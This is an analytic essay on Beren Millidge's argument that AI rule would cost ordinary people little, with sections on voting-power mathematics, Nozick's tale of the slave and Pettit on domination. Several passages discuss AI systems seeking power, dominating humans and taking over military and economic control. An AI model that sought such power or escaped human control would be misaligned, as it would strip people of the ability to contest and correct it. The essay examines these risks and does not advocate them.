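# Whether ordinary people already lack control over humanity's future

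## The claim that AI rule would take little from ordinary people

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry that humans could survive, perhaps in great comfort, but under AI rule, meaning that AI systems make the decisions that shape the collective future and humans cannot overrule them. According to the powerlessness argument, AI rule would take little from ordinary people because they already have almost no influence over governments, economies or technology. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument most fully in a November 2025 essay.

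Millidge was responding to the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as economies, states and cultures come to need human work and thought less. He does not deny that this could happen, but he doubts it would change much for the people living through it because, he says, almost every human who ever lived has lacked this kind of influence.

Millidge supports this claim by describing a median person's life. If she left her job, somebody much like her would take it. Her purchases are too small to affect prices or a company's finances. She has no say in economic booms and busts, though they sometimes put her out of work, and whether she can buy a home or raise a family depends at best on bankers and officials she cannot reach. Her vote almost never changes a result, and if it did, the winner might drop the promises she voted for. In the evening she watches what a recommendation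 algorithm selects. Scientists and engineers she will never meet develop the technology she lives with, and she can influence them only by buying, not buying or voting, which he has already dismissed. Even her children take only some of their beliefs from her, and later generations take fewer. Her genes settled much of her temperament and health before she was born, and she cannot avoid aging and death.

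These items differ in who controls them. Nobody controls ageing, so an AI ruler would take no control over it from anyone, and might give people some if medicine improves as Millidge expects. Some people do set interest rates, but the median person is not among them. Voters decide elections together, though none of them controls the result alone. Much of the argument depends on whether having one vote among millions is like having no say over ageing or interest rates.

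Millidge then remarks that the median person is still reasonably happy. People enjoy their work and friends, find meaning in families and hobbies, and hardly ever crave world-historical importance. He offers this as common observation and cites no survey, but it is plausible. It supports less than he needs, though, because many of these people live under governments that they and their neighbours can vote out, sue or strike against. Their contentment is good evidence that a person can live well with negligible influence of her own, but weak evidence about how she would live if nobody around her had any either.

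He asks why, if powerlessness is the norm, it should matter to her whether humans or AIs fill the roles of the bureaucrats who ignore her, the scientists, the engineers behind her media feed and the financiers who decide her economic fortunes. He suggests that if people still receive some share of output, from capital they own or from transfers, work would become optional and AI governance might serve the median person better than human governance does. He compares this to the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, whose descendants lost their institutional power but mostly still live better than their ancestors, who ruled but could die of smallpox. The parallel is imperfect because those descendants kept the vote and the legal standing that everyone else was acquiring, whereas under AI rule no human would have a share in government.

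### The argument in steps

Millidge does not lay his reasoning out formally, but it comes to this:

1. An ordinary person has almost no influence over collective outcomes, where influence is the degree to which what she does changes the chance of an outcome.
2. What she loses under a new ruler is the influence she had.
3. Her private life under AI rule would be as good as it is now, or better.
4. So she loses little.

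Premise 1 is a claim of fact. Premise 2 is a rule that measures a person's loss by subtracting the influence she has under AI rule from the influence she had before. If she had almost none to begin with, she loses almost none. Someone could accept every item on Millidge's list and still reject that rule because it leaves out a citizen's share in institutions, her right to challenge decisions and her chance to act with others. Premise 3 is a forecast. The conclusion needs it because a person who lost very little influence would still lose a great deal if she also lost her food and housing.

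The evidence on premise 1 consists of the odds that one vote decides a national election, studies of whether voters in the United States and Brazil change policy, and public disputes over AI in 2025 and 2026. Two thought experiments bear on premise 2: Robert Nozick's tale of a slave who gains a vote, and an imagined algorithm that writes perfectly just laws. South Korea's failed martial law of December 2024 bears on premise 3 because it raises the question of what protects ordinary people's lives once rulers no longer need their cooperation. The spread of farming tests Millidge's further claim, which is not part of the four steps, that humanity as a whole has never steered its future.

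### One person's influence and humanity's

Millidge argues for that larger claim by considering increasingly powerful people. A politician may shape some policies but be powerless over cultural change, and a technology billionaire may change how people use an invention but have little influence on the world economy. Even a dictator doesn't control everything at once. Millidge concludes that humanity drifts wherever the interaction of its many agents takes it, and that its values drift too. More bluntly, *Are We Losing Control?* dismisses as absurd the idea that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything, and *The Choice Transition* contrasts the modern world with what people of the 1870s presumably hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

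The claims "no individual has influence" and "humanity steers nothing" are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Suppose that 600 of a village's 1,001 voters choose to dam the river. Reversing any single vote would not have stopped the dam, so each villager's influence, given how the others voted, was zero. But reversing a hundred of the winning votes would have defeated the dam by 501 to 500, so the villagers together controlled the outcome. In a world of rival kings, each king has enormous influence over his subjects, yet quite possibly nobody is steering the world as a whole.

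The powerlessness argument is stronger if humans have never controlled their future together, because AI rule would then take away no collective control. But if they sometimes do, even clumsily, AI rule could destroy a large amount of collective control even if premise 1 is true of every individual.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between control by individuals, by coordinated groups and by humanity as a whole. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular party, and one party can have it while another lacks it. An individual senses, decides and acts within a single mind. A coordinated group, such as a firm or a state, has to keep its members' own goals roughly in line. They think humanity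 differs in kind from both because it has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop.

That concedes a good deal to those who say humanity never controlled its future. But even if humanity has no central authority, it does not follow that people together control nothing, because most self-government takes place in coordinated groups. A parliament or a trade union can set a goal and reach it even though no member could have done so alone. Control also does not require command over every part. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd with a dog, who controls the flock without directing any individual sheep.

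### Kinds of power

A person can have a great deal of control over her own life (whom she marries, what she believes, how she spends an afternoon) and none over tax policy. According to the powerlessness argument, she never had control over collective outcomes and would keep control over her own life. But Millidge's own list suggests the two are less separate, since he says that whether she can afford a home or keep her job depends on decisions made far above her. A change of ruler could therefore affect her private life, so premise 3 has to be a prediction that the new ruler will decide well for her.

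In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power that AI systems might gain and humans might lose. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and Bales is most interested in one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life. Power-over is the ability to get somebody else to do what she otherwise would not. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so power-to, but her patients gain power-to as well. If she gains illegitimate power over another person, however, that person necessarily loses out. Bales therefore rejects the quick inference from "AI systems will become powerful" to "humans will lose power". The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and resources help with almost any goal, which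 is a reason to expect them to seek power-to.

Power-over need not be objectionable. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. He calls illegitimate power-over domination and notes, citing Philip Pettit, that the ability to control people is enough for domination, even if no one uses it. In this sense, people living comfortably under AI would be dominated if it could interfere with them at will and they could not check it, even if it treated them kindly. Bales thinks this kind of domination is plausible once AI systems control the crucial military and economic systems, although he allows that some of them might build institutions to restrain the others. Premises 1 to 3 leave out domination. They cover only what a person can bring about and how well she lives, and a person with a kind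 master may do as well on both as a person with no master.

Bales also distinguishes incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, from disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Almost nobody is incapacitated in this scenario, but disenfranchisement is nearly total. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on whether the outcome is undesirable.

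Millidge could say that most people care about incapacitation and already live with disenfranchisement. But Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean something that happens to humanity as a whole. Humanity avoids it whether a democracy consults everyone or one human dictator decides everything on a whim, so the median person's lack of a say today does not show that it has already occurred. Millidge can fairly reply that the median person has little reason to care about avoiding disenfranchisement in this sense, since rule by a lone dictator would count as avoiding it.

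Collective power lies between the power of a lone individual and that of the species. A group has it if enough members acting together can bring about an outcome, whether or not any one member could. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on AI and political leverage, gives the example of truck drivers. If one driver stays home, nothing changes, but if all of them do, the economy stops. The essay argues that to have a say over its government, a group needs both leverage, through force or through work that the state depends on, and the ability to coordinate. Medieval peasants had leverage because they grew all the food, but they could not use it because they were poor, illiterate and scattered.

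Collective power also comes in degrees. In a constitutional democracy, a large and lasting majority of citizens can probably get a law passed, but a bare majority cannot make a company switch off a data centre next week, because courts, property rights and legislatures stand in the way. Anyone who denies that AI rule would take something away has to show that this collective power is worthless too, not just list things that one person cannot do alone.

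### AI rule and contestability

People can rely heavily on machines without being ruled by AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or curtail humanity's future, accepts that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component of the systems they depend on. But people can also lose effective influence while keeping formal authority. A legislature would be under AI rule if it still voted on AI-drafted laws but could no longer judge them or reject them without serious harm. The disempowerment would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way of regaining their influence.

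The same analysis scores human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence), but leaves unresolved how that influence is distributed among people. The score could therefore be high even if a small elite held nearly all the influence. This leaves room for Millidge's argument about the median person, who gains nothing when other people's power raises the average.

An ordinary person who lacks influence may still have contestability, the standing ability of those subject to a decision to challenge it through channels that can change it. Between 2013 and 2019 the Netherlands used AI systems to flag high-risk applicants for welfare. Chin and colleagues recount that the systems discriminated against certain groups and that thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. One family's appeal can at best correct its own file, but a joint challenge can change the rule applied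 to every file, which also helps families who never complained. Influence doesn't capture this protection because it measures only what a person's own act changes.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) points out that many people harmed by AI decisions today lack the legal, technical and organisational resources to contest them. Its proposals include rights to explanation and redress that people can exercise in practice, accessible auditing tools, standard complaint forms and support for class actions. Where people lack these protections, Millidge's picture is close to accurate. Under AI rule, though, everyone would be in that position. AI rulers might well hear complaints and act on many of them, but they would decide whether a complaint changed anything.

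### Where Millidge limits his claim

Millidge grants that gradual disempowerment is "certainly very bad" from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but he expects most individuals to notice little difference. These views are consistent only if ordinary people have no great stake in what humanity holds in common, which he assumes without argument.

He also makes premise 3 conditional. If a single dominant superintelligence ends up with all resources, humans might keep nothing, because it would have no reason to leave them anything unless its makers had succeeded in giving it goals that include human welfare. His optimism applies to a slower transition to a world of many AI systems, in which existing property rights survive or some of the systems are charitable. Even a tiny share of resources would then be a lot. He estimates that the observable universe contains between 200 billion and a trillion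 galaxies, so a billionth of it would be hundreds of galaxies. By his rough figures, rich societies today spend about 30% of output on welfare and 0.1% on foreign aid, both far more than a billionth, though he warns against extrapolating from such numbers. Fierce competition among the AI systems could eliminate the human share, and he calls the outcome highly uncertain.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* sets a similar condition. It argues that a superintelligent civilisation could support humanity with a fraction of its resources, but only if its AIs care enough about humans not to let them die out. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is more pessimistic. In an interview he said that Western states have treated their citizens well over the last two or three centuries because they needed them. If he is right, Millidge's median person is comfortable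 partly because of the collective power that AI rule would end, so premise 3 cannot simply assume that she would keep her present standard of living.

In a footnote, Millidge allows one exception to his claim that powerlessness is normal. Values have always changed from generation to generation, and nobody has been able to stop it. Advanced AI could make that possible through extreme centralisation of power and minds that copy themselves faithfully, and he sees a small chance that present human values could last and spread this way. People alive now would then have a stake in who governs AI that no earlier generation had in its own rulers.

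## One vote in a national election

The vote is the easiest item on Millidge's list to check, because statisticians and political scientists have worked out the odds that a single vote is decisive, meaning that the result would have been different without it. These odds directly measure influence in the sense of premise 1.

In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) measure the effect of one person's vote as the chance that candidate A wins if she votes for A, minus the chance that A wins if she votes for B, with everyone else's vote held fixed. If she and her neighbours tend to agree, her liking for A is also evidence that A will do well, but they leave this out because her vote doesn't cause A's popularity with the neighbours.

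### Calculating the odds

Putting a number on this requires an assumption about how other people will vote. The best-known approach is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose published in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965. It is the chance of casting a decisive vote if every other voter chooses independently and is equally likely to choose either side. People use it mainly to compare voting rules. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four voters who hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, with 15 needed for a majority. The voter with 2 can never turn a losing side into a winning one, so she has no power, and the voter with 12 has no more power than the voter with 6.

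Suppose a million people choose between A and B by tossing fair coins, and one more person votes as she likes. She decides the election if the million split exactly evenly. The chance of that is about √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of other voters, or roughly 1 in 1,250. The chance is this high because the coin tosses nearly cancel out. A's total has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of only 500 votes, so an exact tie is one of a few thousand plausible results.

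If each of the million voters has a 51% chance of choosing A, A's expected total rises to 510,000. The standard deviation is still about 500, so a tie is now twenty standard deviations from the expected result. This one-point shift lowers the chance of a tie to about 10^-90, leaving a single voter with almost no chance of deciding the election.

Forecasters never know the public's lean as precisely as either calculation assumes. Suppose a forecaster expects A to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and draws the usual bell curve. If shares run from 0 to 1 and the area under the curve is 1, the curve's height (density) at 50% is about 12.1. With a million voters, possible shares are one millionth apart, so the chance of landing on exactly 50% is about 12.1 divided by a million, or 1 in 83,000. Gelman and colleagues use the same rule, dividing the forecast's density at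 an even split by the number of voters.

The answers differ so much because they assume different sources of uncertainty in an election. If each vote is an independent coin toss, the only uncertainty is the luck of each toss, which averages out as the number of voters grows. But a recession or a scandal moves many real voters the same way at once, and a forecaster who misjudges its effect will be wrong about millions of people together, however many of them vote. Gelman and colleagues say that independent voting with a probability other than one half is not a useful model because it gets the average right but still allows almost no error around it.

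They also compare the fair-coin version with real results. With a million voters, it predicts margins of around a tenth of a percentage point, but margins in large elections are typically much wider. It also predicts that margins shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with four times the voters should have margins half as wide. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank far more slowly, roughly as the 0.16th power of the number of voters, so quadrupling the electorate narrows the margin by about a fifth.

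Ties are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them. Of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, none was tied, but about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If every margin within that range was about equally likely, a tie would occur roughly once in 80,000 elections, so it is not surprising that a century passed without one.

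A voter's chance of being decisive depends heavily on the size of the electorate. With the same forecast of 52%, give or take 2 points, the chance is about 1 in 830 for a voter in a town of 10,000 and about 1 in 8 million for a voter among 100 million. Millidge's claim is therefore much weaker for a school board than for a national government.

### Odds in presidential elections

A US presidential candidate wins by collecting a majority of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to whoever comes first there. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) therefore multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if they were. They did this a week before the 2008 election, using state forecasts that included the latest polls. A voter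 in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding who became president. The national average was 1 in 60 million, and in the District of Columbia, which reliably votes Democratic by a huge margin, the chance was below 1 in 100 billion.

Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who ran an open-source forecast of the 2016 election, repeated the calculation for that year. He simulated the election many times, counted how often each state's electoral votes could tip the result, and then used those simulations to estimate the chance of an exact tie in the state. A few of his results show how differently the two chances can combine:

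| State | Chance that its electoral votes are critical | Chance of a tie there, if they are | Chance that one vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Texas | 11% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

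California's electoral votes were critical in well over half of the simulations, but a single voter there had almost no chance of being decisive because nobody expected a close race in the state.

Gelman (2016) argues that a single vote can matter in a close election by triggering a recount or lawsuit, and he seems to be right. He is replying to the common objection that one vote never decides an election, because a count that close would lead to recounts and lawsuits, and judges would pick the winner. Panayotakis points out in *In a democracy, does every vote count?* that even Florida in 2000, the favourite example of people who say that every vote counts, had a margin of 537 votes. To see why one vote still matters, suppose the courts make the outcome uncertain whenever candidate A's total is within 5,000 votes of half. Across that band of 10,000 possible totals, A's chance of winning has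 to climb from near zero to near one, so each extra vote raises it by 1 in 10,000 on average. The election is also about 10,000 times as likely to land somewhere in the band as on an exact tie. Multiplying the two gives the voter about the same influence as if only an exact tie mattered.

Fraud only slightly changes the chance that one vote decides the election. If a cheat can add 5,000 votes for A, one honest vote can still decide the election, but at a different vote count. A chance that the votes don't matter at all would reduce a voter's influence, and Gelman notes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of this would lower a one in a million chance of deciding the election to 0.999 in a million.

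He considers the figures near one in a million fairly solid, because one can also reach them by counting the realistic results in a close state. He calls the figures near one in a billion, which come from states where one side is far ahead, speculative. Such small chances depend heavily on the curve used for the forecast. In the electorate of a million, if the forecaster expects A to get 60%, again with a standard deviation of 2 points, a bell curve puts the chance of a tie at about 1 in 13 billion. Kremp and the 2008 team used a curve with thicker tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) to allow for larger polling errors than usual. With the same centre and scale, that curve puts the chance at about 1 in 7.5 million. If the forecaster expects A to get 52%, the same change of curve only moves the chance from 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 93,000.

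Despite this uncertainty, Millidge is right about the individual voter in national elections. If she votes in fifteen presidential elections with the average odds of 2008, her chance of ever deciding one is about 1 in 4 million. Her vote might also decide who wins the popular vote, or move a rounded result from 50–50 to 51–49, which Gelman thinks could affect how legitimate people consider the winner. But he puts the chance that one vote settles the popular vote at around 1 in 10 million.

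### What a tiny chance can be worth

An election affects everyone in the country, so a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it can matter, even though few people would pay much for the same chance of a benefit to themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that someone who cares about other people should not ignore a very small chance of a very large benefit. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan applied this argument to elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007).

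Suppose that A's victory would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, or $33 billion in total. A vote for A then has an expected benefit of $550 if the odds of it being decisive are 1 in 60 million, and $3,300 if they are 1 in 10 million. Either amount is a good return on an hour spent voting, though the voter's own share is at most a thousandth of a cent. The total expected benefit doesn't shrink as countries grow, because the chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the number of people who stand to gain rises with it.

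This estimate has two obvious weaknesses. It depends on where the voter lives, and on Kremp's odds for Oklahoma in 2016 it falls to about a dollar. It also assumes the voter knows which candidate is better. If she has only a 60% chance of being right, the expected harm from choosing wrongly cancels most of the expected good, and the $550 becomes $110. If she has a 50% chance, the expected benefit of her vote is zero.

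This reply casts doubt on the powerlessness argument's step from having little influence to having little to lose. If a person who cares about her country lost her vote, she would lose more than the size of her influence suggests, though mostly a chance to help others. The reply is consistent with premise 1, since a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is still almost no influence.

Still, in the reply, a vote matters only as a means to good government. Voters who value their votes only for this reason should give them up to an AI ruler they expect to govern better, just as they would gladly let a wiser friend fill in their ballots. Someone who wants to resist even an AI ruler that would govern well needs another reason to do so.

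### Brennan on the powerless voter

In *Against Democracy*, the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan (2016) accepts the odds and concludes that the right to vote does not empower the person who has it. If everyone else in the country decided to interfere with her, he writes, her political rights would give her no more protection than "a bucket provides against a flood". He adds that her vote guards her against domination about as well as a random lottery ticket guards her against dire poverty.

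Brennan argues here against Philip Pettit, who equates freedom with the absence of domination. Pettit and his followers think democracy helps secure this freedom. Brennan answers that any such help comes from institutions such as courts of appeal, deliberative forums and limits on campaign spending, all of which a country could keep without letting everybody vote. He imagines a country where people must pass a test of basic political knowledge to vote, and 95% pass. He doubts that the 95% would then dominate the other 5%. Those who failed might complain that the law treats them as inferiors, but he says this complaint is about status, not power, and addresses it separately.

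If he is right, the choice between democracy and rule by the knowledgeable, which he calls epistocracy, depends only on which produces more just results. One could easily extend the argument to AI rule. If no citizen's own vote protects her, and a sufficiently wise AI system would run better courts, she would seem to have no grounds to complain about losing power when elections end.

But Brennan also says that how we vote matters, even though how any one of us votes does not. His test depends on the first claim, since it would otherwise make no difference who was allowed to vote. That claim also creates a difficulty for his example. Suppose A would beat B by 520,000 votes to 480,000 if everyone voted, and the 50,000 people who fail the test all support A. Without them, A loses by 480,000 to 470,000. Each of the 50,000 could truthfully say that her own vote would have changed nothing, but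 excluding all of them changed the government. If they share interests that other voters neglect, they have lost a good deal of power as a group, whatever happens to their status.

Brennan can correctly answer that a group's power is not any particular member's power, but members still care about what their groups can do. A tenant whose vote never decides anything still gains when tenants become numerous enough that politicians compete for them. It is harder to say whether she also becomes more powerful herself. Two philosophers have tried to show that a voter can have real power even when she is almost never decisive.

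### Contributing without deciding

In *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), Alvin Goldman argues that a vote can help cause a result without being decisive. In the village described earlier, 600 of 1,001 voters chose to dam the river, and any 501 of those 600 votes would have been enough. Each supporter's vote belongs to many such sets of 501, and each of those sets would have fallen short without it. It would be odd to say that none of the 600 helped bring about the dam, since nobody else did. Similarly, if six people could push a car out of a ditch and ten of them push, each has helped move it.

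This account of causation is plausible, and it fits how people feel about elections. Supporters of a winning candidate feel that they helped. When a government turns out to be cruel, the people who voted for it bear some responsibility, even if it won by a landslide.

Goldman's argument is much less plausible as an account of influence. A villager who opposed the dam did not contribute to the result. She could have contributed by switching sides, but the river would have looked the same. Someone who always joined the side about to win could contribute to many results without changing any of them. So premise 1 still stands. The argument bears more on premise 2, which assumes that people lose only the influence they had. Under AI rule, no one would ever again help cause a collective human decision, and people might reasonably mind losing that even if they were never decisive.

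### The power of numbers

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh goes further, arguing that a person gains power when the people around her tend to act as she does, even if she has no power over them. If most people in her country reliably want what she wants, her side keeps winning, and Abizadeh thinks this makes her more powerful than someone whose side keeps losing. If he is right, premise 1 is false for the many ordinary people who belong to stable majorities, because each of them would have considerable power over national decisions.

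*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) describes a permanent minority in a country with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters. The country holds repeated plebiscites on white supremacy, in which all votes have equal weight. Every white voter always votes in favor, every black voter always votes against, and everyone expects this to continue. The black voters plainly have a complaint, and we would like to say that each of them has less power than each white voter.

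The odds of casting a decisive vote don't support that, because they are zero for everyone. The white side would still win if any one voter, white or black, switched sides. Abizadeh therefore, like Goldman, gives credit for votes that help a side win without deciding the result. On his scale for an election with five voters, a vote for the winning side scores 1 if it is one of three such votes, 3/4 if it is one of four and 3/5 if it is one of five. A vote for the losing side scores 0.

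Ingham and Kolodny show that even this does not separate the two groups. A white voter who supports the measure gets partial credit for its passing, while a black voter who opposes it gets none. But if he opposed it he would get none either, and if she supported it she would get almost exactly the same credit as he does. Both have the same two options, with virtually the same credit attached to each, and they differ in that she hates the option that earns credit.

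Abizadeh can find an inequality only by supposing that if one white voter had changed sides, the other white voters would have changed too. A white voter would then win whichever way he voted. But by assumption they vote in secret and he has no effect on them, so they would have no reason to change with him. The fact that white voters always agree does not show that they would have. If two newspapers always report the same scandals, it does not follow that one would have kept quiet if the other had.

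The others would change only if we altered history so that whatever shapes white opinion had pushed all of them the other way. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. Ingham and Kolodny show the problem with it using the example of Jones, who reads the weather forecast each morning and prays for rain only when it predicts rain. It usually rains on the days he prays and stays dry on the days he doesn't. If we let the forecast change, we can say that if Jones hadn't prayed, the forecast would have been dry, and so it wouldn't have rained. By that reasoning Jones controls the weather. If we instead hold the forecast fixed, we get the sensible answer that his prayer changes nothing.

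Ingham and Kolodny also describe an employer who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union if the vote fails, so nobody votes for it. If one worker had voted yes, perhaps the most likely reason would be that the employer never made the threat, in which case all the others would have voted yes too and the union would have won. If backtracking is allowed, then, each worker has the power to bring in the union together with the others. Ingham and Kolodny call this "a cruel joke in the mouth of the boss". They do not deny that the workers as a group could bring in the union.

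When voting is less predictable, a voter who loses more often can have more power. Ingham and Kolodny describe five voters, of whom the first belongs to a structural minority. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose her, and voters 2 and 3 sometimes side with her. Suppose both do so in 40% of elections. She is outvoted in the other 60%, but in that 40% the others split two against two and her vote is decisive. Voter 5 wins 60% of the time, but always by four votes to one, so his vote is never decisive. On Abizadeh's own scale, whichever way they vote, her expected score is higher than his for voting the same way, provided we hold the other votes fixed when we imagine one of them voting differently.

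Abizadeh might reply that to measure how much power a person has because of her place in society, we should ignore the circumstances of any particular election. Ingham and Kolodny accept this, but they point out that we can do it by averaging her power across all possible situations. If having many people on her side adds nothing to her power in any of those situations, it adds nothing to the average. Abizadeh's method would also favour people he does not want to favour. He thinks democratic equality does not require extra votes for libertarians or Bolsheviks merely because they always lose, but if we may imagine a different history for racial groups, it is hard to see why we may not do so for party members.

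This seems enough to defeat the claim that each member of a majority is individually powerful, but the black voters still have a complaint. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that they might object to never getting what they want, to living under white supremacy, or to an inequality of power between groups. The white voters together decide every plebiscite, and no number of black voters could change the result on their own. The objection to inequality between groups matters most for AI rule, because it means that a group can have enormous power even when its members don't each have a share of it.

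### Adding up negligible losses

Even if each person would lose almost no influence under AI rule, it does not follow that all of them together would lose almost none, because voters' collective power is not the sum of their individual chances of being decisive. In the three electorates of a million described above, the voters have the same collective power, since whichever candidate more than half of them choose will win. Yet the sum of their chances varies widely. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each voter has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being decisive, and the sum is about 800. If the forecast is 52%, give or take 2 points, the sum is about 12. If everyone's coin leans to A by one point, it is almost exactly zero. In the country with the permanent minority, every voter's chance is zero, and so is the sum, even though white voters together decide who wins.

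The chances don't add up to the group's power because each is calculated for one vote while all the others stay as they are. AI rule would remove the others too. *In a democracy, does every vote count?* makes a similar distinction about people who stay at home on election day. If such a person is told that the result would change if everybody did the same, she can fairly answer that everybody won't. As Panayotakis says, her staying at home doesn't keep many others at home. But her answer works only because abstaining is one person's choice, so it doesn't apply to a change that takes the vote from a million people at once.

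It is not even clear that each person loses almost nothing. As Brennan says, a woman's own ballot does hardly anything. But her neighbours' ballots may do a great deal to keep a government from taking her house, if enough of them would turn against a government that took people's houses. She would still have that protection if she alone lost the vote, but not if everybody did. Premise 2 counts only the loss of her own influence, which leaves out the larger part of what she loses.

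Millidge could reply that her neighbours' votes are useful to her only because they lead to better treatment, and that under premise 3 she will be treated well anyway. This is fair, but it depends almost entirely on premise 3. It also assumes that good treatment is all she gets from living among voters. Lovett and Zuehl deny this in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. They think people gain something from joint authorship of what they decide, even though no one of them controls it.

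He could also say that voters' collective power is worth little because governments do what they want once elected. Evidence from the United States and Brazil is relevant to that claim, unlike the odds of a tied election.

Some people would lose less than others under AI rule. In the country with the permanent minority, the black voters have little reason to miss a collective power that white voters have always used against them, and they might be far better off under a decent AI ruler. But even their position differs somewhat from being under AI rule. If 500,001 white voters changed their minds, white supremacy would lose by a single vote. Under AI rule, all humans could change their minds and the decision would still stand unless the AI chose to change it.

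## Nozick's slave who is given a vote

The odds of a decisive vote measure what a vote can achieve, but they don't settle whether having one changes a person's standing towards those who rule her. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised that question with a story about a slave. Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, a short passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks readers to imagine that they are the slave in nine successive cases:

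1. A brutal master often beats the slave and calls him out in the middle of the night.
2. The master becomes kindlier. He beats the slave only for breaking stated rules, such as missing a work quota, and gives him some free time.
3. The master has a group of slaves and divides things among them according to need, merit and so on.
4. The slaves work for him three days a week and have the other four to themselves.
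5. They may work for wages in the city, or anywhere else, if they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. He can change that share, recall them in an emergency and forbid risky activities, such as mountain climbing, that threaten his income.
6. He lets his 10,000 slaves discuss and vote on how to use these powers. Only the slave of the tale has no vote.
7. The slave may now join the discussions and try to persuade the 10,000, who then vote without him.
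8. They let him write down a vote, which they promise to count if they split 5,000 to 5,000. This has never happened.
9. They put his vote in with theirs. It settles the matter if they are tied and otherwise makes no difference.

Nozick then asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave, but he does not answer. According to Essential Scholars (2023), the point seems to be that the slave is still very much unfree at the end, though freer than at the start. Nozick remarks after stage 6 that if the master cannot take his powers back, the slave has only changed masters, and now has a single master with 10,000 heads.

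Nozick was attacking democracy with wide powers. He thought a just state could do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, so a majority that decides how much of your earnings to take looked to him too much like an owner.

### The tale run backwards

A defender of the powerlessness argument can use the tale for a different purpose by telling it backwards. The defender starts with a citizen at stage 9 and takes away her vote. The vote never decided anything, so the 10,000 go on making the same decisions. The defender then replaces them with one kindly master whose decisions are at least as good as theirs, which puts her back at stage 5. If that master is an AI, she lives under AI rule, but she keeps most of her earnings and can work where she likes. No step seems to have made her much worse off.

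But the second step takes away 10,000 other votes as well as hers. The slave might not mind the others losing their votes, since they were using them to rule him. A citizen would mind only if her neighbours' votes somehow protected her. So the tale raises the question, which the voting odds did not, of why 10,000 voters should count as her protectors and not her masters.

The small steps in Nozick's tale would not by themselves show that the slave is still a slave at the end. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking enough of them does, and slavery might end in the same gradual way. But as *A Heap of Slavery* points out, the argument also relies on what all nine cases have in common. In each, other people decide how much of the slave's earnings to take and what to forbid him, and he cannot stop them. Anyone who thinks that citizens are better off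 than the slave at stage 9 has to name something that they have and he lacks.

### Pettit on kind masters

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the slave lacks protection from other people's power. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts from the Roman idea that a slave depended on his master's will however much the master let him do. In Pettit's sense, an agent interferes with someone by removing one of her options, penalizing it, deceiving her about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent dominates her if it can interfere more or less at will with her basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for flourishing in her society, such as speaking, associating and moving house.

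An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her in what she says about politics, even if he lets her say what she likes, because she speaks with his permission. Likewise, the master's growing kindness in the first five stages improves the slave's life but does not make him any freer in this sense, because he still does everything by permission.

States interfere with people constantly by taxing them, regulating them and locking some of them up. Pettit thinks this need not dominate anyone, because people can control the power that interferes with them. In one of his examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. The friend then keeps the man from drinking that night, but is following the man's instructions. No citizen can instruct the state like this. Citizens disagree about what it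 should do, so they have to control it together, in a way that also protects each of them.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012) Pettit sets three conditions on that control:

- It must be individualised, so that citizens have equal access to it and each has a share.
- It must be unconditioned, so that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. If ministers could cancel elections whenever they disliked the likely result, voters would influence the government only by its leave. What prevents this, in Pettit's view, is largely that people would resist and the government knows it.
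- It must be efficacious, meaning strong enough to actually shape what the government does.

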